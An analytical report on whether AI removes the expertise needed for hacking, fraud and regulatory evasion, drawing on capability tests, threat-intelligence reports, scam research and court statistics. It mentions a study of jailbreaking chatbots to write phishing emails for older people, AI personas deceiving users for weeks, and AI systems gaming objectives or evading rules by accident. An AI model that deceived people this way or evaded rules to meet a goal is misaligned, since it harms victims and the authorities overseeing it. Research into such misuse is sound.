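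These networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. The results therefore can't show how a model would do against a bank with a security team watching its network. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can exploit systems with weak security, and plans to add active defences to its tests. The lack of defenders is more realistic for a small hospital with old equipment and nobody on watch at night. Both models date from the first half of 2026, so current ones can probably do more.

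Anthropic has published more direct evidence about the expertise barrier. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*, Anthropic engineers "with no formal security training" asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find serious vulnerabilities and had a complete, working exploit by morning. If that is typical, the model can do overnight the kind of work that took BUSBY's researchers weeks. But engineers at an AI company know far more about software than most people, and this was an anecdote rather than a trial with a comparison group.

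In an earlier test, Anthropic used smart contracts. These programs hold and move cryptocurrency, so the value of a flaw was easy to calculate. The company chose contracts that criminals had robbed after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have read about the thefts. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found flaws worth a combined $4.6 million. Because criminals had already robbed these contracts, the result is stronger evidence that the models can match human criminals than that they can find flaws criminals missed.

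### What attackers do with AI

Capability tests don't show who uses the models or for what. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combined the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage.

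Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 users, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, which is different from an exploit. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to spread from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, partly because the scoring gives such activities a high weight.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving towards more dangerous uses, but acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also left out banned accounts when they knew too little to classify the activity, so the sample doesn't represent everyone who misuses Claude, or computer attackers in general.

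Guru and colleagues found that users' technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28²). The number of different techniques a user used was an equally poor guide to risk. The researchers argue that what now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers is *orchestration*, meaning how well they set up AI to carry out the stages of an attack by itself.

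The weak correlation is evidence that skill matters less than one might expect, at least among people Anthropic caught. The claim about orchestration has much less support. The catalogue has no category for orchestration, so it couldn't be measured across the 832 accounts. The evidence is mainly one espionage campaign from 2025, which received the maximum score of 100 although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

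Anthropic suspects that a state sponsored that campaign, so its operators may have been highly skilled. Setting up an AI system to run an attack could be a new kind of expertise. The company's September 2026 report suggests that this expertise won't stay scarce for long, because anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the campaign's set-up. Script kiddies also downloaded their tools, but the new software can adapt to the target.

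### The undergraduates and other cases

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) says that two Chinese undergraduates ran one of the operations in the September report. Anthropic's own, more cautious account identifies two of the operators as undergraduates but does not say how many others there were. It calls the activity a sustained espionage operation.

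The group had Claude look for flaws around the clock, even when its members were away. One line of research, on network and security devices, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. RAND's interviewees needed about a month to find one flaw worth exploiting, so one expert would have needed roughly a year to find as many. This comparison overstates what the group found, because a possible flaw may turn out to be useless. But the group's research also produced working exploits for several families of these devices, which the exploit market had valued less than phones and browsers.

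The operators targeted about fifty organisations. They stole students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's systems, and took citizens' names, telephone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Some of their break-ins used weak or stolen passwords rather than exploits, so Anthropic's account doesn't show how much of the damage depended on the new flaws.

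The case of a French-speaking activist fits Ptacek's prediction more closely. Working alone, the activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software, and broke into at least four websites with it. The activist targeted European political parties, news media and think tanks, and used a different flaw to take about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Little of this would have interested someone who could sell exploits for $100,000. Anthropic sees the case as AI turning a low-level activist into an advanced attacker, but doesn't establish what the same person could have done without AI.

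The criminals linked to ShinyHunters mostly started with stolen logins. After breaking into one software provider, they took about 34 hours to collect more than 2,100 sets of credentials belonging to over 40 corporate customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work. This case supports Jericho's view that attackers can usually manage without advanced exploits. That view isn't very reassuring, though, because AI reduced the labour needed after the break-in.

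A Russian espionage group used AI for work that would otherwise have taken skilled people's time. When security products began to detect its malware, AI agents altered the malware until it went undetected. The group already had experts, so the case is evidence that AI speeds up skilled attackers, not that it lets unskilled ones do the same work. Anthropic considers the speeding up and broadening of whole attacks a more serious danger than the mass production of exploits.

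Academic research on cybercrime forums suggests much less change. University of Edinburgh researchers saw gradual change rather than a revolution, perhaps because criminals who already relied on tools are only swapping one source of ready-made code for another when they use a chatbot.

The two kinds of evidence don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic reports on the most striking users it catches, while forums show what ordinary criminals are willing to discuss. A few people could be doing much more with AI while most carry on as before. This would probably be slow to show up on forums, because someone with a private supply of new exploits has good reason to keep quiet, and someone who gets help from a model has less need to ask strangers. But if AI had already turned large numbers of beginners into capable attackers, at least some of them would probably boast about it.

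### Twice as many flaws

If the expertise barrier is eroding quickly, attackers should be exploiting more flaws. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

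If attackers keep using 1.4% of flaws while the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number they use doubles from 700 to 1,400, and defenders have twice as many urgent repairs to make.

That conclusion holds only if the share measures the same thing in both years, and a direct count gives a different result. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted about 200 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Because the number of published vulnerabilities had grown sharply, the share exploited this early had fallen.

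Attackers may exploit many of the 2026 flaws later, so the final number could still double. The number also depends heavily on the definition. By the end of 2025, attackers had used 422 of the vulnerabilities published that year, but VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts 884 vulnerabilities first known to have been exploited in 2025, including flaws published in earlier years. Comparing the first count for one year with the second for another would make exploitation appear to have doubled even if it had not changed.

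The count shows no surge in early exploitation in the first half of 2026. This is evidence against the idea that AI had already caused a large increase in attacks on newly published flaws, but it is a weak test of Ptacek's forecast, which he made only three months before the period ended.

The totals are even less useful for judging AI's part in the attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for vulnerabilities in general. But the count covers only publicly reported discoveries, which people usually report so that the flaw can be fixed. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it, and one who exploits a flaw found without AI may still have used AI to exploit it.

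Changes in record-keeping also affect the totals. VulnCheck links a rise in exploited vulnerabilities since 2024 to security companies that began to register many more flaws in WordPress add-ons. Each flaw counts once, whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand, so the totals would not change if AI helped criminals attack far more victims through the same 200 flaws.

The records may be least complete for the equipment Ptacek worries about most. Experts told RAND in 2017 that the main public list of vulnerabilities contained only about half of those in a larger private database. They thought the missing ones were mostly in industrial, automotive and medical systems, and that many had never been fixed.

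## Fraud

A shortage of skill mainly limited the slow, personal kinds of fraud. To court a stranger abroad and sell them a fake investment, a swindler needed fluent writing in the victim's language, a convincing identity, forged documents, a working website and weeks of patience. AI can help with all of these, but some had been far greater obstacles to fraud than others.

### Which skills protected whom

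Language used to protect people from swindlers who didn't speak theirs. Someone who wrote poor Italian, for example, could hardly keep up a romance with an Italian for a month. That protection has largely gone, at least in writing. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a swindler wins someone's affection or friendship and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. They interviewed 145 insiders, from trafficked workers to money launderers. Starting in late 2024, they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate messages into languages such as Arabic and Spanish, adjust their tone and draft replies. Language may still have been a barrier in speech, since ReliaQuest found that criminal recruiters in 2025 were advertising for growing numbers of people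 who could deceive victims in English.

A swindler also had to look and sound like the person they claimed to be, at least when a victim insisted on a video call. Some scam operations kept stand-ins for these rare calls. By 2025, at least three-quarters of the insiders asked about AI described fake faces or voices, including short video calls with a swapped face. A real person still has to do the talking on a face-swapped call, which may be why the studio behind the fake dating apps in Anthropic's September 2026 report still paid people to make live calls.

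The need for skill in forgery and technical work probably protected people less, because fraudsters could buy the results. One trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a team leader had put the price of a copied investment website at little more than $200. The FBI warns that criminals now use AI to produce identity documents, cloned voices and fake videos, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). AI removes only a small cost for criminals who could already buy good forgeries cheaply.

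Every victim needed a new conversation, so scammers could not buy this patient work ready-made. They therefore looked for people who had money, seemed lonely and replied quickly, and dropped those who had little money or persistent doubts. Some of the people they dropped might well have paid eventually, but scammers made more by spending the time on someone else.

Suppose, with invented figures, that courting one person takes 60 hours of labour at $2 an hour, and that someone of modest means has a 1% chance of losing $5,000. The swindler would spend $120 to make an expected $50, so the person isn't worth pursuing. If AI can hold the same conversation for $5, the swindler can expect a profit.

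### Forced labour in place of skill

Crime syndicates in Southeast Asia used force to get the patient labour that their scams require. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Many of the workers were trafficked or lured by false job offers. Managers threaten them with violence if they miss their quotas and keep them in debt by overcharging them for everything; one worker was billed for "breathing seaside air".

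The syndicates also reduced the skill the work required. They gave recruits scripts to copy and paste, lessons in manipulation and a ready-made character to play, so people with no experience could start quickly. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made the first contact with victims and built their trust. The other 13% ran the business, maintained the technical systems, extracted the money and laundered it. These percentages come from a single division, but insiders elsewhere described the same split between junior and senior work.

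The shortage of skilled liars was already a weak barrier to fraud before language models arrived. Scripts had let unskilled workers carry out romance fraud, much as downloadable tools let unskilled people hack, and coercion had made the labour cheap. Insiders said operations had not automated more mainly because trafficked workers still cost less than AI. Gressel and colleagues heard of small trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once, but not of any operation that had fully automated the weeks of trust-building.

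That comparison of costs dates from 2024 and 2025 and will change if AI gets cheaper or police raids make compounds more expensive to run. Compounds are hard to hide because they need buildings, guards and large numbers of unwilling workers, some of whom escape and talk. An automated operation would have far fewer potential witnesses. Losing those witnesses would matter less if, as an estimate cited by Gressel and colleagues suggests, fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught. Automation could also reduce the demand for forced labour, though the researchers don't expect it to free the people in the compounds any time soon.

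### A week of conversation with an AI

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do the junior workers' job by itself. Their volunteers came mostly from a university community. Each volunteer texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each, and believed that both were human. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

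Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI (*p* = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Several described it as a good listener.

The difference in installations is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, and they gave different excuses, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners had neither the experience of real scammers nor the fear that drives workers in a scam compound. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, whereas many real targets stop replying in the first few days. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

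Even so, the AI kept up a false identity for a week and did at least as well as people with brief training. That is enough to threaten the jobs of the junior workers, who build trust before a senior colleague takes over. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Picking the likelier machine out of two partners is also much easier than suspecting a single friendly stranger, and nobody tells a real victim that an AI may be involved.

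### Phishing

Phishing messages, which trick people into opening a link or giving away information, take much less time than a romance scam. The scarce skill was tailoring the message to its reader, which is called *spear phishing*. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 12% of people clicked on a link in the control emails, compared with 54% for emails by human experts and 54% for emails that AI produced without help. Letting a person correct the AI's work raised the figure only to 56%. AI had already matched the experts in this test, and a fraudster gained mainly by no longer needing an expert to write each email.

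In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) later tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers, recruited through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. They sent 268 emails, one to three per person, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025), the researchers used nine different emails from five chatbots, and five of the nine drew clicks. The test was not designed to rank the chatbots.

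The 11% does not measure uplift, because nobody in the study received an email written by a person. The real-world rate may be higher, since the volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails and received several within a few days. However, people who click do not always lose money. One person who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

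Results vary widely with the design of the test. In *When Trust Overrides Caution*, Lukins, Chitare and colleagues sent highly personalised emails to 41 members of the public, and 90% of the older participants and 65% of the younger ones entered personal information on a fake website. Entering information is a more serious mistake than clicking, yet these rates are far higher than Heiding and Lermen's 11%. The difference mostly reflects how the researchers chose their participants and how much they knew about them, so it is a poor guide to how good a particular method or model is.

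### Jobs that people could not do

North Korea sends workers to take remote technology jobs under false identities, and their salaries help pay for its weapons programmes. The workers used to need years of training at elite universities, which limited how many the government could send. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes operators who appeared unable to write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude, but still passed interviews and kept their jobs. About 80% of their use of Claude looked like everyday work in an existing job, and another 10% was preparation for interviews.

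This is among the clearest published cases of AI removing an expertise barrier to fraud, because the scarce skill, the training that supplied it and its substitute are all known. The fraud was unusual in that the employers were satisfied with the work, but were deceived about who was doing it and where the money went. AI helped the operators pretend to be programmers, and also wrote programs that worked.

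Anthropic, though, inferred what the operators could not do only from what they asked Claude. Good programmers also ask AI to do routine work, and any skilled operators who managed without Claude would be missing from the evidence. Still, some of the examples suggest real ignorance. In one, which Anthropic simulated for publication, an operator needed help to understand a colleague's remark about a picnic. The company estimates that each operator can now probably hold several jobs at once, but doesn't say how many do. The FBI estimates that these schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that figure includes schemes that don't use AI.

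The same report describes a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram that helped romance scammers write emotionally convincing messages to victims in countries including the United States, Japan and Korea. It had more than 10,000 users a month. This figure indicates demand for the chatbot but not how much harm it did, because some users may have tried it once and others may have defrauded dozens of people.

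Automation had gone further by 2026. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its operators wrote some messages themselves with ChatGPT and left others to an automated chatbot. The studio behind the fake dating apps automated nearly all the conversation. Its AI personas sent each user an average of about 94 messages in two weeks. According to Anthropic, the people the studio hired also had little to write, because a smaller AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

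The studio also made its money differently from scam compounds, which look for a few victims who will each lose a great deal. Its dating apps charged for the conversation itself, and users had to keep buying in-app coins to go on sending messages. This business needs a very large number of cheap conversations, which AI supplies. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress, and the personas stayed in character. Anthropic does not estimate how much the users lost.

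### Music without musicians

Streaming fraud takes money from a royalty system without deceiving any listener. The fraudster uploads tracks and uses software to play them, so the streaming service pays royalties for an audience that doesn't exist. Fraudsters used to need musicians or stolen music to supply the tracks, but they can now generate them with AI.

Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the French streaming service Deezer has found more than 42 million AI-generated tracks since it launched its detection tool, and that it keeps them out of its recommendations. According to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian report from July 2026, Deezer receives about 90,000 such tracks a day, which on the busiest days is more than half of all uploads. They account for only 1% to 3% of plays, and Deezer thinks that up to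 85% of the plays of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent.

Fraudulent plays of AI music therefore made up at most about 2.6% of all plays (0.85 × 3%). Deezer also leaves manipulated plays out of its royalty calculations, so the ones it detects earn nothing. It has started to delete the tracks involved, along with AI-generated tracks that nobody has played for six months. AI made the once-scarce tracks almost free to produce, but the fraudsters still had to get paid, and Deezer controls the payments. The figures leave out any fraud that Deezer missed, and a service with weaker detection might lose much more.

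### What the official figures can't separate

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to AARP, the American association for older people. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion of that, an increase of about 60%. The FBI attributes $8.6 billion to investment fraud and $929 million to romance fraud. Romance-baiting could fall into either category, because the scammer uses a romance to draw the victim into an investment.

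The FBI counted losses involving AI separately for the first time that year. KTVU puts them at $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses, from 22,364 complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and that the FBI thinks the true total could be higher.

The figure is very likely an undercount, because it depends on victims knowing that AI was involved. Most of Gressel and colleagues' volunteers thought an AI was a person after talking to it for a week. A victim in Spain is unlikely to find out that a model translated the affectionate messages. Most frauds are also never reported to the FBI.

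But the figure may also exaggerate the losses AI caused. If victims lose $100 million in frauds that involve AI, and the criminals would have stolen $80 million of it anyway by older methods, AI caused $20 million of the losses. The FBI can at best count the $100 million. Some complaints may mention AI only because the fraud was, for example, a fake investment in an AI company.

AI-related complaints averaged about $40,000 in losses, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The gap may reflect the type of fraud rather than the use of AI, because investment fraud accounts for about 71% of AI-related losses but only 41% of losses overall, and its victims tend to lose large sums. The FBI has published the AI figure for only one year, so there is no trend to examine yet.

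Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if all of the $893 million had been new, it would explain only about a fifth of the increase. AI that victims didn't notice, better-organised syndicates or a greater willingness to report could explain some of the rest, but the totals aren't detailed enough to distinguish between them.

### Getting the money out

A fraudster who has deceived someone still has to collect the money and keep it. Banks can stop or reverse payments, and investigators can trace them, so fraudsters often use *money mules*, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on. A mule may back out, get caught or keep the money, and a bank may close the mule's account.

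This adds a term to Florêncio and Herley's condition for a profitable mass attack. What matters to the criminal is how much of the victim's loss they end up with:

*profit per target = v × k × L − c*

Here *v* is the chance that the target pays, *L* the amount they send, *k* the share the criminal keeps, and *c* the cost of each attempt. AI lowers *c* and may raise *v*, but it affects *k* much less. In the earlier example, the person of modest means had a 1% chance of losing $5,000, and AI cost $5. If the criminal keeps 60% of the money, the expected profit is $25. If banks and mules leave the criminal only 5%, the result is an average loss of $2.50 per target.

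For large syndicates, *k* is evidently high enough. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that over four years criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through accounts linked to scams. The victims send the money themselves, believing they are investing it, and the syndicates then move it through long chains of transactions. Moving money is therefore a much bigger obstacle for a newcomer with a chatbot than for an organisation that already launders billions.

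Even a syndicate may run short of people for the final stage. Insiders consistently told Gressel and colleagues that only senior specialists run the fake platforms, launder the proceeds and persuade victims to invest, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. In the division in Myanmar, about 39 of the 300 staff did this and the other senior work. If those 39 were already fully occupied, replacing the other 261 with AI would lower the division's costs but not increase the amount it stole. If the division could retrain the 261 for senior work, it could handle up to 7.7 times as many victims (300 ÷ 39). The real increase would probably be well below that, because people who are good at persuading victims to invest are scarce and some senior staff don't deal with victims. AI may eventually learn to do the persuading too, although insiders did not yet trust it to.

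There are other reasons to expect losses to grow more slowly than fraudsters' abilities. Once one fraudster has taken a person's savings, another can't take them, and people who receive a dozen charming messages from strangers every week may stop answering them. The most likely new victims are people whom scam workers used to drop because they had too little money. If AI makes it worthwhile to pursue them, the number of victims could rise much faster than the total amount stolen. A $3,000 loss from a $4,000 savings account barely changes a national total of $20.9 billion, and the victim may never report it.

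## Evasion of regulation

People and companies can get around an authority and its rules in three ways. *Lawful avoidance* means arranging things so that a rule doesn't apply or costs less, as when a company moves part of its business to a country with lower taxes. *Unlawful evasion* means breaking a rule and hiding it, for example by leaving income off a tax return. *Overloading* means sending an authority more claims, objections or appeals than it can deal with properly. Each filing may be lawful, and the people who send them may not intend to cause any delay.

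The line between avoidance and evasion can stay unclear until a court rules. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) explains that US taxpayers who disclose a strategy may escape penalties if it has a "reasonable basis" in the law, even if it would fail in court. Many strategies meet only that standard, and the taxpayers who use them hope to avoid an audit.

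### What advice cost

All three used to require specialists or a lot of effort. Many US tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, according to Blair-Stanek and colleagues. Their experts needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each of 36 known strategies, so even copying an old idea would cost a client about $9,000. Overloading was expensive too, because someone suing in a US federal court has to find a legal basis for the claim, set out enough facts and follow complicated procedures, which most people couldn't do without a lawyer.

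Governments could leave rules loose because few people could afford to exploit them. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the whole system of lawsuits assumes that suing is expensive and annoying, and that some legal provisions exist on paper but not in practice. Governments can also tolerate tax loopholes that are expensive to use. Suppose a loophole saves people 1% of their income but requires $20,000 of advice. Only people who earn more than $2 million a year would come out ahead, and the government may decide that the lost revenue isn't worth a new law. If AI provides the same advice for $200, anyone who earns more than $20,000 would come out ahead.

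For clients who could pay, the barrier was low, as the United States discovered around 2000.

### The tax-shelter wave

In the mid-1990s a large market developed for abusive tax shelters, arrangements that existed mainly to reduce taxes. According to Rostain's *Sheltering Lawyers*, they cost the US Treasury tens of billions of dollars a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found that 207 of the 500 largest US companies had bought shelters from accounting firms between 1998 and 2003, according to Accounting Today.

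The accounting firm KPMG sold tax shelters to wealthy individuals. In 2005 it admitted to a fraud that had produced at least $11 billion in false tax losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion, according to *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), by the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Prosecutors said the firm had looked for clients who needed at least $10 million or $20 million in losses. KPMG's fees for the four shelters in the case came to $128 million, or about 1.2% of the losses. On average, a client who wanted a $10 million loss therefore paid KPMG about $116,000, plus fees to law firms and others, so nobody with an ordinary salary could have been a customer.

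The clients also needed opinion letters, in which accountants or lawyers declared that a scheme was legitimate. These letters were supposed to justify the losses if the IRS asked about them. KPMG admitted that its letters were false. According to the charges, the people who provided the letters had also helped to design and sell the shelters, and the IRS would have considered the letters worthless if it had known this.

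The schemes could not work without advisers to write professional opinions, so the government could stop a firm's sales to all future clients by acting against that firm. Under an agreement with the government, KPMG had to close its practice advising wealthy individuals on tax, stop selling ready-made tax products and accept an outside monitor. By October 2005 prosecutors had charged 19 people, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment of 19 Individuals Filed in KPMG Criminal Tax Fraud Case* (2005). They dropped the charge against the firm after it complied with the agreement, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

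An adviser in this position is a *gatekeeper*, a professional or firm whose help an act requires and who can refuse to give it or report the act. At KPMG, internal objections didn't stop the shelters. Prosecutors alleged that the firm's leaders approved them even though its own tax experts had warned that they were close to frivolous. Rostain describes a similar split among lawyers, with individual tax lawyers deeply involved in the shelters while their professional bodies supported stricter duties for anyone writing an opinion letter.

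Expertise had already become cheaper per client in these years, because a firm could design a shelter once and sell it many times. AI could go further and design a scheme for each taxpayer. It can also draft an opinion letter, but it can't sign one as a qualified adviser, which still matters to taxpayers who want protection from penalties. A taxpayer willing to risk penalties can do without the letter, and the IRS then has no firm to investigate and no client list to obtain.

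### Loopholes as vulnerabilities

Schneier described this danger before chatbots became common. *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) extends the idea of hacking from computers to social systems. In a summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, he describes a tax code as a set of algorithms with inputs and outputs, where loopholes are vulnerabilities, avoidance strategies are exploits, and tax accountants and lawyers are the hackers. An AI trained on the world's tax laws, official opinions and court rulings might find loopholes that no human has noticed.

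Somebody could ask an AI to find ways around regulations, or an AI could evade them by accident. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* recounts Schneier's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to avoid triggering its bumper sensors without learning to avoid objects. Similarly, a company might tell an AI system to reduce its costs and not realise that it did so by evading a regulation. Schneier worries more about these accidents than about deliberate searches.

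In *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?*, Schneier warns that hundreds or thousands of new loopholes could overwhelm governments, although the same AI could help to close them. He had earlier called the automated search for such loopholes "science fiction, but it's not stupid science fiction" (*Hacking the Tax Code*). Digital Today reported that by 2026 he was citing the success of models like Claude Mythos at analysing software as a reason to expect similar success with tax codes.

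AI will probably find tax loopholes less reliably than software flaws, because trial and error is much less useful in tax law. A model can test a software exploit at once, but a tax strategy may wait years for an audit and a court ruling, and a judge can reject a scheme that fits the wording of the law but has no purpose except to save tax. The loopholes AI does find could stay open longer, however, because closing one may take an act of parliament, while a software company can often fix a flaw in days.

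### Finding the loopholes first

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme have proposed a system, Shelter Check, that would let researchers, the IRS, Congress and the courts find tax strategies before accountants and lawyers do. They described this goal in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), an article about a tax calculation that GPT-4 got wrong.

A 2025 paper describes a test built from 36 strategies that taxpayers had used, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. Public descriptions leave out details to avoid helping imitators, so experts had to reconstruct the steps. A model therefore could not do well just by remembering what it had read.

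In the hardest task, the researchers gave a model the relevant laws, some facts about a taxpayer and a goal, and asked for a complete strategy. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new, since the researchers found no trace of it in court decisions, IRS documents or the other sources they searched. Both models date from 2024.

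Newer models were poor at spotting strategies that didn't work. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that it would certainly fail, then asked the models whether the result was at least arguable. An expert would have said no every time, but OpenAI's o3 classed 12 as arguable, Gemini 2.5 classed 14 and Claude 4 classed 20. When asked whether the strategies were *correct*, all three models rejected every one, but that result means little because the researchers had kept rewriting the faulty steps until the models rejected them.

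Suppose a tax authority has one model propose 100 strategies, of which 31 work, as with o1-preview. A second model, as good as o3, then screens them. It keeps nearly all of the 31 but also about a third of the 69 that don't work, which leaves roughly 53 for an expert to check. This saves about half of the experts' time. The errors matter less to a taxpayer who only wants an argument that sounds reasonable and will gamble on not being audited.

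Blair-Stanek and colleagues acknowledge that their research could help tax avoiders as well as tax authorities. They shared all 36 strategies with IRS researchers but withheld 31 from publication, partly to keep them from people who want to use AI for tax avoidance.

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, tried a more systematic method. They translated a small set of tax and company laws into formal rules, and a program then generated thousands of ways to organise the same multinational business. If the law treated equivalent businesses equally, they would all keep about the same profit after tax. Some kept far more, and the program traced the difference to particular provisions. It rediscovered a notorious arrangement that multinationals had used until about 2020. A known scheme is easier to find than a new one, though, and the method works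 only for laws that somebody has already translated. The researchers also ask whether AI could make tax planning available to everyone, which would be fairer but would cost governments more while a loophole stayed open.

### How good are current models at legal work?

Models have improved a lot since these tests. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) collected recent scores in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. On LegalBench, a set of short legal reasoning tasks, the best score rose from about 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, which sets longer pieces of legal work, the share of tasks the best model fully completed rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October.

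In a separate run of that benchmark, a model met about 83% of the individual requirements. At that rate, it would complete about 16% of tasks with ten independent requirements (0.83¹⁰). No model completed a whole case on another test, LegalReasonBench. The researchers who reported this result work for the company that produces the test, but the independent tests also found a gap between doing parts of a job well and finishing it.

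As of the latest figures, the price of elaborate legal advice had not fallen, and companies were not doing much more of the work themselves. Either change might be expected if AI had made such advice plentiful. The hourly rates of the 100 largest US law firms rose by about 9% in 2025. Companies' own legal departments employed 29.0% of privately employed lawyers in 2024, compared with 28.7% in 2019.

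However, a top firm's prices could also rise because AI improves its cheaper competitors. In the paper's economic model, the clients who care most about price leave, and the firm can charge the others more. Demand did grow faster at cheaper firms, but work had been moving to them since before generative AI. The price and demand figures therefore can't show how much of the barrier to complex avoidance remains.

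### Counting the filings

Overloading leaves much better evidence, because authorities count what they receive. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), Shah and Levy studied US federal civil cases other than prisoners' petitions. Cases involving people without a lawyer had made up about 11% of the total for nearly two decades, but reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. Their number rose to 41,490, from an average of 23,210 a year before AI, and nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs rather than defendants.

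The average case also created more work. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 entries in the court record during their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Because there were also more cases, total entries per court were 158% higher. The cases took about as long to finish as before, so judges were somehow absorbing the extra work.

Some evidence suggests that AI contributed to the increase. Shah and Levy ran a detector of AI-written text on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, compared with one false alarm among 800 from before AI. Zhang and colleagues found that by 2025 the rate of self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more among other people than among prisoners filing petitions in the same districts, or 5.7 points more after allowing for earlier trends. Prisoners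 are an imperfect comparison, because about 90% of them already represented themselves and their rate had little room to rise. But the increase was largest in suits that require a lot of drafting, and there was none in California's small claims courts, where the claim is a one-page form. One would expect both patterns if AI was helping people to write.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, gives a reason for caution about attributing the rise in lawsuits filed without lawyers to AI. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after the release of ChatGPT, up from 4,152 before, so the increase made up about 35% of the later cases. Yet in the two types of case he examined closely, only 13.9% of complaints written without a standard form showed signs of AI drafting, after subtracting expected false positives. Some people probably edited the AI's text or used it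 only for advice. If they didn't, something else must have contributed to the increase.

Applications to Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes between workers and employers, have risen similarly. The commission used to receive just above 30,000 a year, according to the law firm Gadens. In the ten months to April 2026 it received 44,039, according to The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase* (2026). That is a rate of about 53,000 a year. The commission's president, Adam Hatcher, said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI is the main cause, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. He also said the workload was affecting the commission's ability to hear important cases and decide them on time.

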